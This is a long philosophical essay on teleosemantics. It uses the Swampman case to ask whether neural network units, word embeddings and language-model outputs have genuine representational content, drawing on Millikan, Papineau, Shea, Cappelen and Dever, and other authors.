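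Davidson thought that his replica would mean nothing by its words and have no thoughts, at least until it had acquired a history of its own. It couldn't recognise his friends, for example, because it had never met them. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, a paper first published in 1996, contrasts this reason with her own. She had reached the same conclusion about a chance duplicate in 1984, but because it lacked an evolutionary history, not a personal one. Critics found the conclusion incredible and turned the case into an objection to historical theories of content:

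1. Swampman has thoughts about the world as soon as he appears.
2. He has no history of selection or learning.
3. Therefore content doesn't depend on such a history.

The second premise is true by stipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, nobody designed Swampman and no machine copied him from Davidson. So the dispute is about the first premise. Teleosemanticists agree that whatever happens physically and chemically in Davidson's brain also happens in Swampman's, but they deny that Swampman's states are true or false.

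### Why Millikan and Neander reject the first premise

A real kind, in Millikan's sense, is a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so we can study a few and learn about the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of genes from the same pool and selection keeps removing harmful changes. Samples of gold also form a real kind, but they are alike because they share an inner structure.

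Davidson belongs to two such kinds, one with other humans, whose ancestry he shares, and one with Swampman, whose inner structure is exactly the same as his. No kind contains both Swampman and other humans. If humans generally have a salivation reflex, Davidson probably has one, and so Swampman probably has one too. Millikan accepts this inference but says that it works only because we have described Swampman as Davidson's double. Lightning could just as well have made something slightly different from Davidson or, by further small changes, an elephant or the Eiffel Tower. Knowing about humans therefore gives us no reason to expect any particular feature in things that lightning makes, and human psychology doesn't cover Swampman. His brain doesn't have the function of thinking, and none of his organs can work well or badly, because nothing in his past sets a standard for them.

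Karen Neander defended a similar view in *Swampman meets swampcow* (1996), using the example of a cow that forms by chance. Biologists count an animal as a cow only if it descends from cows, so the swamp cow isn't a cow, however closely it resembles one. According to Millikan, Neander held that philosophers should not change the biologists' definition. Millikan agrees about how biologists use the word but thinks the dispute would be merely verbal without an account of why the usage matters. She bases that account on real kinds. Neander had also explained in 1991 why we are tempted to give Swampman's eyes a function. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so we assume his eyes are too.

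A critic could accept all of this and still say that Swampman thinks. He isn't human, and perhaps his eyes aren't for seeing, but it doesn't follow that his thoughts are about nothing.

Millikan's other argument addresses this critic. Suppose we try to work out whom Swampman is thinking about from how he would react to people. He would greet Davidson's wife by name, but he might also use that name to greet her sister Elise in the garden, or a lookalike from Australia. To say he has the wife in mind, we have to discount some of these reactions, and it's hard to find a rule for doing so. We could ask how he would react in other possible situations, but then we have to decide whether she may wear a disguise, whether he may use a telescope, and whether we may put him among the mechanical rabbits at Disneyland when we want to know what he means by "rabbit".

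If only normal situations count, we need a standard for what is normal. Conditions that are normal for one creature aren't normal for another, and people also learn to recognise different things in different conditions. Davidson learned to recognise his wife in particular circumstances, so we can look for a standard in his past, but Swampman has no past.

### Whether representation is like water

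Papineau's reply, in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), allows that Swampman may satisfy our everyday idea of a thinker. But Papineau presents teleosemantics as an empirical claim about what representation is, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. XYZ would be fake water, and imagining it doesn't refute chemistry. On this view, Swampman would similarly be a fake representer. Millikan (2010), in *On Knowing the Meaning*, supports the general approach by arguing that we can't discover the meanings of basic empirical terms by reflection alone.

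This reply works only if swamp creatures are imaginary. If there were many real ones, scientists could not have found that all representers share a history of selection.

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Being H₂O makes something water because it explains how water behaves. Water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but that empirical fact doesn't explain how it behaves and isn't what makes it water. A history of selection likewise doesn't explain how a brain state behaves now, since Swampman's states behave the same way without it.

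Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together in its members. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and large mouths because selection shaped each of them to catch flying insects. Representational systems also evolved many times and share several features. They recognise the same thing from different angles and in different light, they build intermediate representations, such as representations of edges, and they adjust their responses through learning. Selection explains why an animal with one of these features usually has the others.

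This is a good answer for animals, but Papineau's conclusion, taken literally, excludes every trained network. He holds that something is a representational system if and only if natural selection shaped it to help animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Yet image classifiers also recognise things from many angles and detect edges as an intermediate step. If the same features occur together in networks, whatever explains this has to cover training as well as evolution. Papineau could broaden his account without changing it much, since he already allows that cultural selection and selection among connections in the brain can give things functions.

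Shea concedes more to the critic, since he thinks that Swampman's states acquire contents once he starts learning from feedback. Landau and Keren welcome this reply because it means that a language model needn't have an evolutionary history either. But Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, notes that Swampman would appear with the thought that he had been sitting in a seminar room a moment earlier. Most people would call that thought false, but on Shea's view it can't yet be true or false. A network with frozen weights never starts learning, so its states would never acquire contents in this way.

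### Functions from present facts

Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but base functions on present facts, which lets Swampman's states have contents from the start. On Bence Nanay's theory, an organ's function is to do whatever would improve the organism's inclusive fitness. Even a heart that has stopped has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, like the body's regulation of its temperature. For him, a brain state represents prey if some mechanism regulates it so that it matches the presence of prey.

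In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) argues that these theories rely on what a mechanism would do in certain conditions, and that both ways of choosing the conditions cause problems. If the actual conditions count, Schroeder's theory implies that a blindfolded person's mistaken visual image of the room represents nothing, because their visual system can't correct it. Nanay's theory likewise implies that the states guiding a severely injured animal's movements lose their contents if nothing it does improves its fitness. But people can have visual images in the dark, and injured animals still act.

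The alternative is to count only what a system would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve in water without the film. Perhaps a blindfolded person's visual system similarly keeps its ability. But then we need to explain why good light and healthy eyes are standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that the visual system's design makes them standard, and in biology design comes from selection, so the theory would depend on history after all.

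Hundertmark leaves open two responses. One would be to find a basis for standard conditions that doesn't depend on history. The other would be to follow Gualtiero Piccinini and look at what a type of organ regularly contributes, rather than at what a single organ can do. But the second response would require us to say which type Swampman's organs belong to, which was Millikan's original difficulty.

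The dilemma also applies to a classifier whose camera has its lens cap on. If the dog unit is still about dogs because it would track them in decent pictures, something has to make decent pictures the standard. The obvious candidates are the training pictures and the pictures its makers had in mind, and both belong to the classifier's history. Networks don't breed, so Nanay's theory gives their parts no functions unless we replace fitness with something like usefulness to the people who run them. Schroeder's theory has a different problem. Once the weights are frozen, an ordinary classifier contains nothing that corrects the dog unit when it responds to a horse.

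### Five ways to get a set of weights

Networks can get their weights in more ways than brains can get their connections. The table gives the likely verdicts on whether a network's states have contents, assuming that training can give functions and, in the last column, that usefulness replaces fitness.

| Where the weights come from | Selection or training history | Shea's task functions | Present facts |
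|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | No | No | No |
| A random draw that equals a trained network | No | Not until it learns or someone gives it a task | Yes |
| An exact copy of a trained file | Yes, inherited | Yes | Yes |
| A compressed, merged or distilled model | Depends on the method | Yes, if it still does the task | Yes, if it still works |
| A person writing them by hand | Only through the person's purposes | Yes, by design | Yes |

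All the theories agree that a network with random starting weights has no representational functions. One of its units might happen to respond slightly more to dogs than to cats, but nothing has used that difference, and it isn't useful to anyone yet. Engineers choose how widely the starting values are spread so that signals neither fade out nor blow up as they pass through the layers. The spread may therefore have a function, even though no single weight does.

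On Millikan's view, an exact copy of a trained file differs from Swampman because it belongs to a line of reproductions, even though the copy itself has never been through training. Each weight has its value because the original had that value, and a different original would have led to a different copy. Papineau's example of a kind whose members are alike for this reason is the copies of *Moby Dick*. They share the same words because they come from the same original, not because their paper has a common inner structure. The copied dog unit has no earlier successes of its own, but it is there because the original unit helped to label dogs, just as a newborn's heart is there because its ancestors' hearts pumped.

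Changing one bit of an 8-bit weight can shift it by half its range, which might stop the dog unit from responding to dogs. In a copy of the trained network, this is a malfunction, because the unit inherited its function from the original. If a random draw produced the same damaged file, nothing would have malfunctioned, because no part of the file ever had a function. Copying can only pass on functions that the original has, so a copy of a random file has none either.

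Compression usually preserves the line of descent. If rounding turns a dog weight of 0.98 into 1, the new weight still depends on the old one, so it plausibly inherits the function.

Merging means averaging the weights of two or more networks. It works best when the networks come from the same earlier network and their parts still do the same jobs, and otherwise it can go badly wrong. For example, the earlier two-weight network learned to reproduce its input with both weights near 1 or both near −1. Averaging those two solutions makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. Each merged weight comes from two useful parents, but the parents' middle values had opposite signs, so they shared no way of working that the merged network could inherit. It seems best to say that a merged part inherits a function only if the corresponding parts had the same role in both parents.

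In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually starts from random weights, so it inherits none of the teacher's units and gets its functions from its own training. That can change what counts as an error. If the teacher gives a dimly lit horse a 70% chance of being a dog, the student's loss on that picture is lowest when the student gives 70% too. An exact copy of the teacher would be repeating an inherited mistake, but the student would be doing what its training encouraged. The student's answer is then an error only if the engineers' wish for correct labels sets the standard.

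The mug-sorting network was small enough for an engineer to write by hand. If one had, its middle values would still help put mugs on the right shelves, and Shea would give them the same contents because someone designed the robot for that task. Dretske would treat the network like a thermostat, whose function depends on what its builder believed. Hand-written networks are also relevant to Papineau's comparison with water, because they are real and have no history of selection or training. But they are hardly accidents, and a historical theory can include them if their history includes the engineer's purposes, which have their own history.

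### A trained network by chance

The closest match to Swampman is a file of random weights that happens to be identical to a trained network's file. A classifier with 990 inputs, 1,000 middle units and 10 labels has a million weights, with 990,000 leading into the middle units and 10,000 leading out. At 8 bits per weight, the chance that random bits match them all is 2^−8,000,000, or about 10^−2,408,240. Reordering the middle units, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so about 4 × 10^2,567 different files would work equally well. Counting them all raises the chance to only about 10^−2,405,672.

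Papineau can safely treat this network as imaginary, but it is otherwise a cleaner case than Swampman. Biologists object that throwing amino acids together wouldn't make haemoglobin, because the molecules wouldn't stick. Millikan considers making Swampman by reversing Davidson's decay instead, and concludes that he would then run backwards, with memories of what he was about to do. A file of weights raises no such difficulties, because every string of bits is as possible as any other. We also know exactly what the chance network would do, because the weights alone determine its output for every input.

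This suits an argument that Richmond makes using Swampman. Richmond accepts that Swampman may not belong to our kind, but compares the case to experiments that disable part of a brain to see whether a task depends on that part. If Davidson were sent to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists weren't told which was which, they would use the same methods and arrive at equally good explanations of how their subject remembers things and finds its way around. If explanations that mention representations work just as well without a history of selection, they don't depend on one, so the definition of representation shouldn't require it.

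For networks, we know how the trial would turn out. The two laboratories would receive identical files, so no test of the network's behaviour or workings could tell the files apart. This makes the chance case a stronger objection to the claim that we need a network's history to predict its outputs.

It's less clear that it counts against a historical account of error. The weights determine the dog unit's response to every possible picture, including spaniels, dimly lit horses and patterns of static that no camera has ever taken, but they don't determine which responses are mistakes. For the trained network, we can appeal to the successes that shaped the unit. The chance network has no such history, and "dog" and "dog or dimly lit horse" fit its weights equally well, so we would have to choose a task for it. Millikan had the same trouble deciding which of Swampman's reactions should count.

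Shea makes the related point that without a history, Swampman has nothing to succeed at. Richmond replies that scientists can describe the behaviour as a pattern, or as success by some standard that doesn't involve selection. If they describe only a pattern, there are no errors to explain. The second option is more promising, but the standard has to come from something other than the weights.

People also have intuitions about Swampman's consciousness that they don't have about a small classifier. Many philosophers think that experience depends only on what is currently happening inside the body. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and its seeming to him that something is red looks like a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denied that experience depends only on present inner facts, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious creature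 must have states with content. Few people would assume that an image classifier has sensations, so it's easier to accept that its chance duplicate represents nothing.

Another response is to distinguish two senses of "optimised" and choose between them. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post replying to a comment by James Diacoumis, takes the meaning of something to be what it has been optimised to reflect. A thing is historically optimised if some past process optimised it, and structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by supposing that it serves some purpose well. Swampman and the chance network are only structurally optimised. But if structural optimisation is enough for meaning, then "1+1=2" also means something when drifting gas particles spell it out, as they must somewhere in the universe at some point. The post treats both definitions as acceptable.

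Diacoumis wants an account on which Swampman has thoughts but the gas has no meaning. He requires a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. The chance network would also pass this test, since its earlier layers feed its later ones. But Diacoumis admits that without a history there may be many candidate consumers, and so no settled content. Another commenter argues that most people formed by chance would have nonsensical memories, so anyone who imagines a coherent Swampman has done the optimising by selecting him. The same is true of anyone who picks our file out of 2^8,000,000 possibilities, but that choice doesn't explain why the file contains the weights it does.

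Someone who found such a file could change its status by using it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes that content requires structures that *remain* in place for a reason that gives them functions, which allows them to have first arisen by accident. If engineers test the chance network and keep it because it labels pictures well, its performance explains why it is still on their disk. If other people then copy it for the same reason, the dog unit exists in the later copies partly because it helped the earlier ones to recognise dogs. Useless weights are copied too, but the dog unit is one of the parts that made the file worth copying. Similarly, a helpful mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it but can have one in that animal's descendants.

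## Designers, loss functions, data and language as sources of function

Engineers who keep a network because it labels pictures well may still care about something the labels don't record. Suppose developers want a network that detects tumours in chest scans. They have 1,000 scans but can't be certain which patients had tumours, so they use radiologists' opinions, which a clerk typed into a file as labels. The loss function rewards agreement with those labels. Half the scans come from a cancer hospital whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner, and 90% of these are labelled "tumour". The other half come from a general hospital whose scanner prints no mark, and only 10% of these are labelled "tumour".

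A network that used only the mark would match 900 of the 1,000 labels. Suppose training produces a network that uses both the mark and shadows in the lung. One of its units activates in response to either and pushes the output towards "tumour". At least four things helped to shape this unit, and each suggests a different condition under which its activation is correct. The last three columns of the table apply these conditions to scans that all activate the unit. In the mistyped case, the unit activates because of noise in the image.

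| Source of the function | The activity is correct if | Harmless scar that a radiologist took for a tumour | Clear scan without a mark, label mistyped as "tumour" | Healthy patient at the cancer hospital, correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' intentions | The patient has a tumour | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The radiologists' opinions | A radiologist thought there was a tumour | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
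| The loss function | The label is "tumour" | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Regularities in the data | The scan has a feature that went with the label "tumour" | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

A network unit, like the frog's signal, has several possible contents. Nobody designed the frog, but some of the unit's possible contents come from people's purposes, so we also have to ask how a person's purpose could give a function to a unit they don't know about.

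### What the developers intended

A corkscrew is for removing corks, even if it is so badly made that it has never removed one. Selected-effect theories can explain this in two ways. Factories keep making corkscrews of a certain shape because earlier ones removed corks, so the shape has a history of success, as the heart does. A newly invented tool has no such history, so Millikan appeals to derived functions. An intention has the function of bringing about what it represents, and something made to carry it out gets its function from the intention, as a new bee dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces it.

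On this account, the whole detector is for detecting tumours, however badly it does so. The unit's function is harder to explain, because the developers have no view about the unit. Bakers once raised bread with sourdough without knowing that it contained yeast. But they kept the cultures that made good bread, so it is reasonable to say that the yeast was there to make the bread rise. Similarly, if the developers keep the network because it finds tumours, the unit can get a function from contributing to that success.

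At these two hospitals, responding to the mark did help the network find tumours. So the unit's activity could represent that there is a tumour. On that reading, which the developers would want, the activity misrepresents a healthy patient at the cancer hospital.

But a second team might want to predict radiologists' opinions, perhaps to study their mistakes. If this team used the same scans, labels, starting weights and procedure, it could end up with an identical network. When a radiologist mistook a scar for a tumour, the output "tumour" would be an error in the first team's network and a success in the second team's. This difference is easy to accept for the outputs, since the two teams use them differently, but harder to accept for the unit, because neither team's aim affected how training shaped it.

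The case would change if the first team had tested several networks against biopsy results and discarded those that did badly. The team's interest in tumours would then help to explain why this network, with this unit, still exists. Intentions seem to matter most for internal states when they affect what training produces or which networks people keep afterwards.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list two alternatives to designers' intentions as the source of a system's function: whatever promotes the system's own survival, in a suitably adapted sense, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. A detector might survive commercially by agreeing with the radiologists who recommend it. But a hospital that already employs radiologists would benefit most when the detector finds a tumour they missed. Cappelen and Dever don't choose between these options.

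### What the loss and the labels settle

Neither tumours nor the unit appears in the loss function. Suppose radiologists say "tumour" for 70% of the scans with a certain kind of shadow, although only 50% of the patients with that shadow have a tumour. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the radiologists' label, the average loss on these scans is about 0.61 if the network gives "tumour" a 70% chance and about 0.69 if it gives the true figure of 50%. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network towards the radiologists' opinions where they differ from the facts about who has a tumour.

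This is a good reason to say that training gave the *network* the function of matching labels, but it gives little support to the claim that the unit represents labels. Every useful unit helped to lower the same loss, including units that respond to ribs or edges. If we read content directly from the loss, all these units would represent the same thing, and we couldn't explain how they differ.

The formula for the loss also affects which mistakes a network learns to avoid. Suppose a scan is labelled "tumour", and the network lowers its estimated probability p of a tumour from 1% to 0.1%. The squared error rises by less than 2%, but −log p rises by half, so training with −log p discourages confident mistakes much more strongly. Cappelen and Dever use this difference to ask whether the formula could change what an output means. Their example is a credit-scoring system called SmartCredit, which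 makes extreme errors about bitcoin speculators. They describe two versions of their theory, one for each formula, on which SmartCredit's output might mean "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk".

Cappelen and Dever's theory starts from externalism, the view that what we mean depends partly on things outside us. On Saul Kripke's version, someone names a thing, and others pick up the name intending to refer to the same thing. SmartCredit has never named anything or intended to refer to anything. Cappelen and Dever answer that such theories are too closely tied to how humans happen to communicate, and that we should look for a more general pattern that includes other systems. They suggest that training can play the role of naming. On their account, SmartCredit's output is about high risk because it was rewarded in training for matching cases that someone had labelled as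 high risk.

We still have to decide whether the output's content depends on what the labeller intended or on what the labelled cases have in common. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a programmer called Pat wrongly marks three people as high risk. The output could mean "high risk" or "high risk or one of those three people". The same question arises for the mistyped labels in the tumour file.

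Cappelen and Dever would choose between theories of meaning by asking which would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. A doctor can do more with the information that a patient has a tumour than with the information that a clerk would have typed "tumour", so this principle may well favour a theory on which the content is about tumours. But it also makes content depend again on what interpreters find useful, which is a problem teleosemantics was meant to solve.

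The principle is more plausible for outputs, which people interpret, than for internal states, which Cappelen and Dever mostly leave for later work. They also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better than its makers at detecting cancer, find a medically more useful category, or drift towards features of the blood that nobody cares about. They find it plausible that many questions about what such outputs mean have no answer until speakers decide on one.

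### Why the data made the unit useful

The loss explains why training favoured outputs that matched the labels, but only the data explain why this produced a unit that responds to shadows and marks. If both hospitals had used the same scanner, responding to the mark would not have helped predict the labels, and training would not have favoured connecting that response to the output.

On a theory like Neander's, which bases content on what a state has the function of responding to, the unit might therefore represent "shadow or mark". The unit would then be correct about a healthy patient at the cancer hospital, and the mistake would come later, when the network outputs "tumour" because of the mark. Suppose the general hospital buys a scanner that prints the mark. A network that used only the mark would output "tumour" for every patient there and match radiologists' judgments for only about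 10% of them. On this reading the unit would still perform its function, but the regularity that had made it useful would be gone.

Tumours are also part of the explanation. They cause shadows, which lead radiologists to say "tumour", and patients with tumours tend to go to the cancer hospital, which prints the mark. Without tumours, neither the shadows nor the mark would have predicted the labels so well. But if the radiologists had routinely mistaken a harmless kind of rib for a tumour, responding to that rib would have lowered the loss just as well, and tumours would not have explained why. So whether training connected the unit to tumours depends partly on how good the radiologists were, which nobody could discover by examining the network and its loss.

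On Shea's account, a system can get its task from either feedback or design, and for the mug robot both gave nearly the same task. For the tumour detector, feedback stabilised agreement with labels, while the designers meant it to find tumours. If both outcomes are robust enough, the detector has two tasks, and the unit may have a different content in relation to each. Anyone who says the unit has made a mistake should then specify which task they mean.

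### Words that already have a use

Now suppose the developers add a language model that writes reports, and it produces the sentence "There is a mass in the left lung." Radiologists use "mass" for a large growth. The word had this use before anyone built the model, so the output has a possible source of function that a bare number lacks.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's words can have meaning through public language even if its internal states aren't about the world. One of his arguments relies on Millikan's account of language, in which speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in a certain way, because this benefits both. Millikan calls this the word's stabilising function. Statements typically have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and they do this through a regular correspondence between sentences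 and states of affairs, as with the bee dance. A new use of a word gets its function from the earlier uses that explain it, whatever the speaker is thinking.

If an ant happened to trace "mass" in the sand, the marks would mean nothing, because the word's history wouldn't explain the ant's path. A language model writes "mass" because of how people have used the word. Grindrod doesn't extend this to a very simple model that chooses each word based only on the one before, because it would pick up too little about why people used the words. But that model's words also descend from meaningful ones, so descent alone doesn't seem enough to exclude them.

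Grindrod's other argument adapts Gareth Evans's account of names. In Evans's account, a community keeps a body of information about whatever a name refers to. Some people add to it through direct contact with the thing, while others only draw on it, as we all do with the name "Aristotle". On this account, a language model can use names by drawing on this information, without direct contact with anything it names. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the community's practice, but Grindrod considers a version without this requirement.

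According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, we can't do without intentions. Their argument is short:

1. A string of letters could mean many things, and it has a particular meaning on an occasion only if someone produces it with suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would call her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. Her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. They add that any expression could belong to many possible languages, so even unambiguous words need a speaker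 who is following one set of conventions. These intentions needn't be conscious plans, since it is enough that a thought about the animal led her to choose those words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by saying that training teaches a language model only to predict tokens, and that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in both senses. They say we treat the output as meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that we can learn from it.

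The claim about vectors is true only of the start of the process. Grindrod explains that a transformer, the design used in current language models, begins with one vector per word and then adjusts it according to the surrounding words, so "mass" gets a different vector near "lung" than near "priest". This adjustment helps Millikan's account with ambiguity, though it doesn't amount to an intention. The surrounding words affect which earlier uses explain the new one. In a scan report those are mostly medical uses, so the word can have its medical meaning without anyone intending it. In other cases, such as a pun, the earlier uses may be too mixed to settle the word's meaning.

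Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistical properties as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this case against the claim that language models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The case doesn't count against Millikan's account, because she never claimed that the weights determine what the words mean. On her account, the English* model's words would have English* meanings because they came from English* speakers.

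The bat example is a stronger reason to think that intentions matter when a person speaks, but it doesn't show that words can have meaning only through intentions. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that such disputes conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. We can say that the scan report's sentence about the lung is false of a healthy patient without deciding whether the model has asserted anything. The sentence is false even if the unit that led to it correctly represented a mark.

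Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives the makers a larger role. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone tries to use it in Brussels, because there are norms for its proper use. Ruyant thinks the makers of a language model set similar norms, and that the model represents a class of appropriate text. The makers define this class when they remove duplicates, insults and text that looks too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and again in post-training. On this view, talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which we imagine how a suitable conversation would go. The text can still have real effects once a person adopts it, as an engineer's imagined bridge becomes real when someone builds it.

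On this view, the sentence about the lung is an example of what an appropriate report might say, and a doctor turns it into a claim about a patient by signing it. That is a sensible way to treat a draft, but Ruyant's reasons for denying that the outputs represent the world directly are less convincing. One is that many tokens are pieces of words and don't stand for anything in the world. But a printed word can stand for something even though its letters don't. Another is that the makers trained the model on text, not on data from the world. People also learn about many things only by reading, though, and what they then write is still about those things.

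Ruyant also warns that a model may not have absorbed the values its makers intended, and may have picked up others from the data. The hospital's mark is a simple example of this problem. The makers can decide what the system is supposed to do, but training may not produce a system that does it.

### Whether a borrowed function is the system's own

People chose the detector's loss, supplied its labels and gave the words in its reports their use. Someone could therefore argue as follows:

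1. The unit has its function only because people chose what training would reward.
2. So its function comes from those people's purposes.
3. A function that comes from something else's purposes isn't the system's own.
4. Therefore the unit has no function of its own.

The argument leads to a regress. The developers used gradient descent, an optimising process, because of what they wanted. Learning shaped what they wanted, and evolution shaped how they learn. If a function stopped being a system's own whenever an earlier optimising process explained it, no human thought would have a function of its own either.

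A defender of the argument can reply that people borrow nothing from evolution, because it has no purposes, while the detector borrows from people, who do. This difference is real and explains why the regress ends, because natural selection doesn't need anyone to choose its goals. But the third premise is still doubtful. Shepherds bred and trained sheepdogs to work for them. If a state in a dog's brain represents a sheep leaving the flock, the state belongs to the dog and is about the sheep, even though the dog has it because of what shepherds wanted. It is hard to see why the representation would belong more fully to the dog if its ancestors had acquired the same ability by hunting in the wild.

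The unit is there because its activity helped the network to match labels, not because it helped the developers to have children. So something at the end of the chain can lack the function of spreading genes, even if evolution explains why the developers have desires at all.

A more useful test of whether a function is the system's own is whether the function would stay the same if the developers changed their minds about it. If they announced that the unit was for detecting broken ribs, its training history would be the same, and so would any function which that history had given it. But they could change the meaning of a bare output number by printing a different word beside it. The function of the whole detector is somewhere in between, because a hospital could start using it to predict opinions instead of tumours. The detector would have a new use immediately, but the unit's selected-effect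 function would change only if success in that use began to explain why the unit was still there.

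## Whether next-token prediction yields representations of words or of the world

A language model can write a scan report that is false of a patient even if none of the model's internal states are about patients. What those states are about is a separate question, and pretraining makes it hard to answer because the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Poland is", and a pattern of activations leads it to predict "Warsaw". Training favoured the weights behind this pattern because predictions like this one were right. The pattern's function might be to track which word usually follows that phrase, or which city is the capital.

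Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment in 2020 that favours the view that next-token prediction yields representations of words. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, without knowing any English. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

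Bender and Koller asked whether their imagined octopus, which learns to reply to English messages from the patterns in them, understands English. Representation doesn't require understanding a language, since a frog's signal can be about food. For teleosemantics, it matters more why the octopus's learned states helped it to reply, and whether actual coconuts are part of the explanation.

### How Word2Vec learns from neighbouring words

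Mallory (2023), in the talk *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, began with Word2Vec, a much simpler system than a modern language model. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced Word2Vec in 2013 to learn a vector, called an embedding, for each word. It was one of the first widely used methods for learning embeddings, and no later fine-tuning complicates its history.

Training uses pairs of words that occur near each other. As *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) explains, Word2Vec uses one vector for a target word and another for a neighbouring word, and the neighbour's probability depends on their dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). The probability of finding the neighbour c near the target t is

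P(c | t) = exp(u_c · v_t) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_t)

Here v_t is the target's embedding, u_c is the neighbour's vector, and the sum covers every word w that could have been the neighbour. The loss is −log P(c | t), so gradient descent changes the embedding by the rule

v_t ← v_t + η (u_c − Σ_w P(w | t) u_w)

This moves the embedding towards the vector of the neighbour that actually appeared and away from the probability-weighted average of all the neighbours' vectors.

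For example, suppose "barked" and "purred" are the only possible neighbours, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the embedding of "dog" starts at (0, 0).

1. The text contains "the dog barked", so the program takes "dog" as the target and "barked" as the neighbour.
2. Both dot products are 0, so each possible neighbour has a probability of 0.5.
3. With η at 0.5, the embedding of "dog" moves to (0.25, −0.25).
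4. The probability of "barked" near "dog" is now 0.62, and that of "purred" is 0.38.

If the text also contains "the puppy barked" and "the cat purred", the same step moves "puppy" to (0.25, −0.25) and "cat" to (−0.25, 0.25). "Dog" and "puppy" now have the same embedding although they never occurred together. (Training also changes the neighbours' vectors, but not in these first steps, because the change is proportional to the target's embedding, which starts at zero.) As training continues, the predicted probabilities approach the frequencies in the text, so if nine in ten neighbours of "dog" are "barked", the predicted probability of "barked" given "dog" settles near 0.9.

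This calculation does not involve real dogs. If people had always written that dogs purr, the embedding would have moved towards "purred" just as easily.

### Embeddings as descriptions of contexts

Mallory's later paper of the same name applies a consumer-based theory to Word2Vec and concludes that its embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for simple representations that both describe and direct. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the descriptive part must match some state of affairs for the consumer to do its job, and the directive part guides what the consumer does. A beaver's tail slap, for instance, means both that there is danger and that the other beavers should dive.

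Mallory holds that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. In the example above, we can take the consumer to be the calculation that turns embeddings into probabilities. The embedding of "dog" describes "dog" as a word that often occurs near "barked", and directs the calculation to give "barked" a high probability. Mallory also argues that regular changes to embeddings correspond to regular changes in their contents, as with the bee's dance. Doubling the embedding of "dog" to (0.5, −0.5) raises the probability of "barked" to 0.73, so the new embedding would describe a word that occurs near "barked" more often.

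Artiga argues that if we add the pushmi-pullyu idea to the core claims of teleosemantics, all representations turn out to be pushmi-pullyu representations. If so, calling embeddings pushmi-pullyu tells us little about them in particular. But whether embeddings are about words or the world depends on their descriptive part, which Artiga's objection doesn't affect.

Mallory's conclusion seems right for Word2Vec. We can fully explain why an embedding lowered the loss by citing which words occurred near each other. An embedding also stays the same in every sentence, so it can't register anything about the situation a particular sentence describes. A language model's activations change with the sentence, so they might represent more.

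*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that LLMs with only pretraining represent the world. It takes both their activation vectors and the features within them to represent co-occurrence statistics. It also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world. If so, a model's good answers about Poland don't show that any of its states are about Poland.

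Klein (2025) defends a similar view on different grounds in *What do Language Models Model?*. Klein argues that human language depends on forms of computation richer than sequence processing, which is the most the transformer architecture supports, and concludes that language models are models of their training text, not of human abilities. Even if this is true, it does not settle what the models' states are about, because representations in very different formats can be about the same thing. For example, a bee's dance and an English sentence can both be about where to find nectar.

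### Indirect links to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a language model's states can be about the world. On its account, a state must carry information about the thing it represents and have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Text helps meet the first condition because people write it in response to the world. For example, they usually describe events in the order they happened and mention related things together. A model trained on their writing is therefore indirectly connected to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

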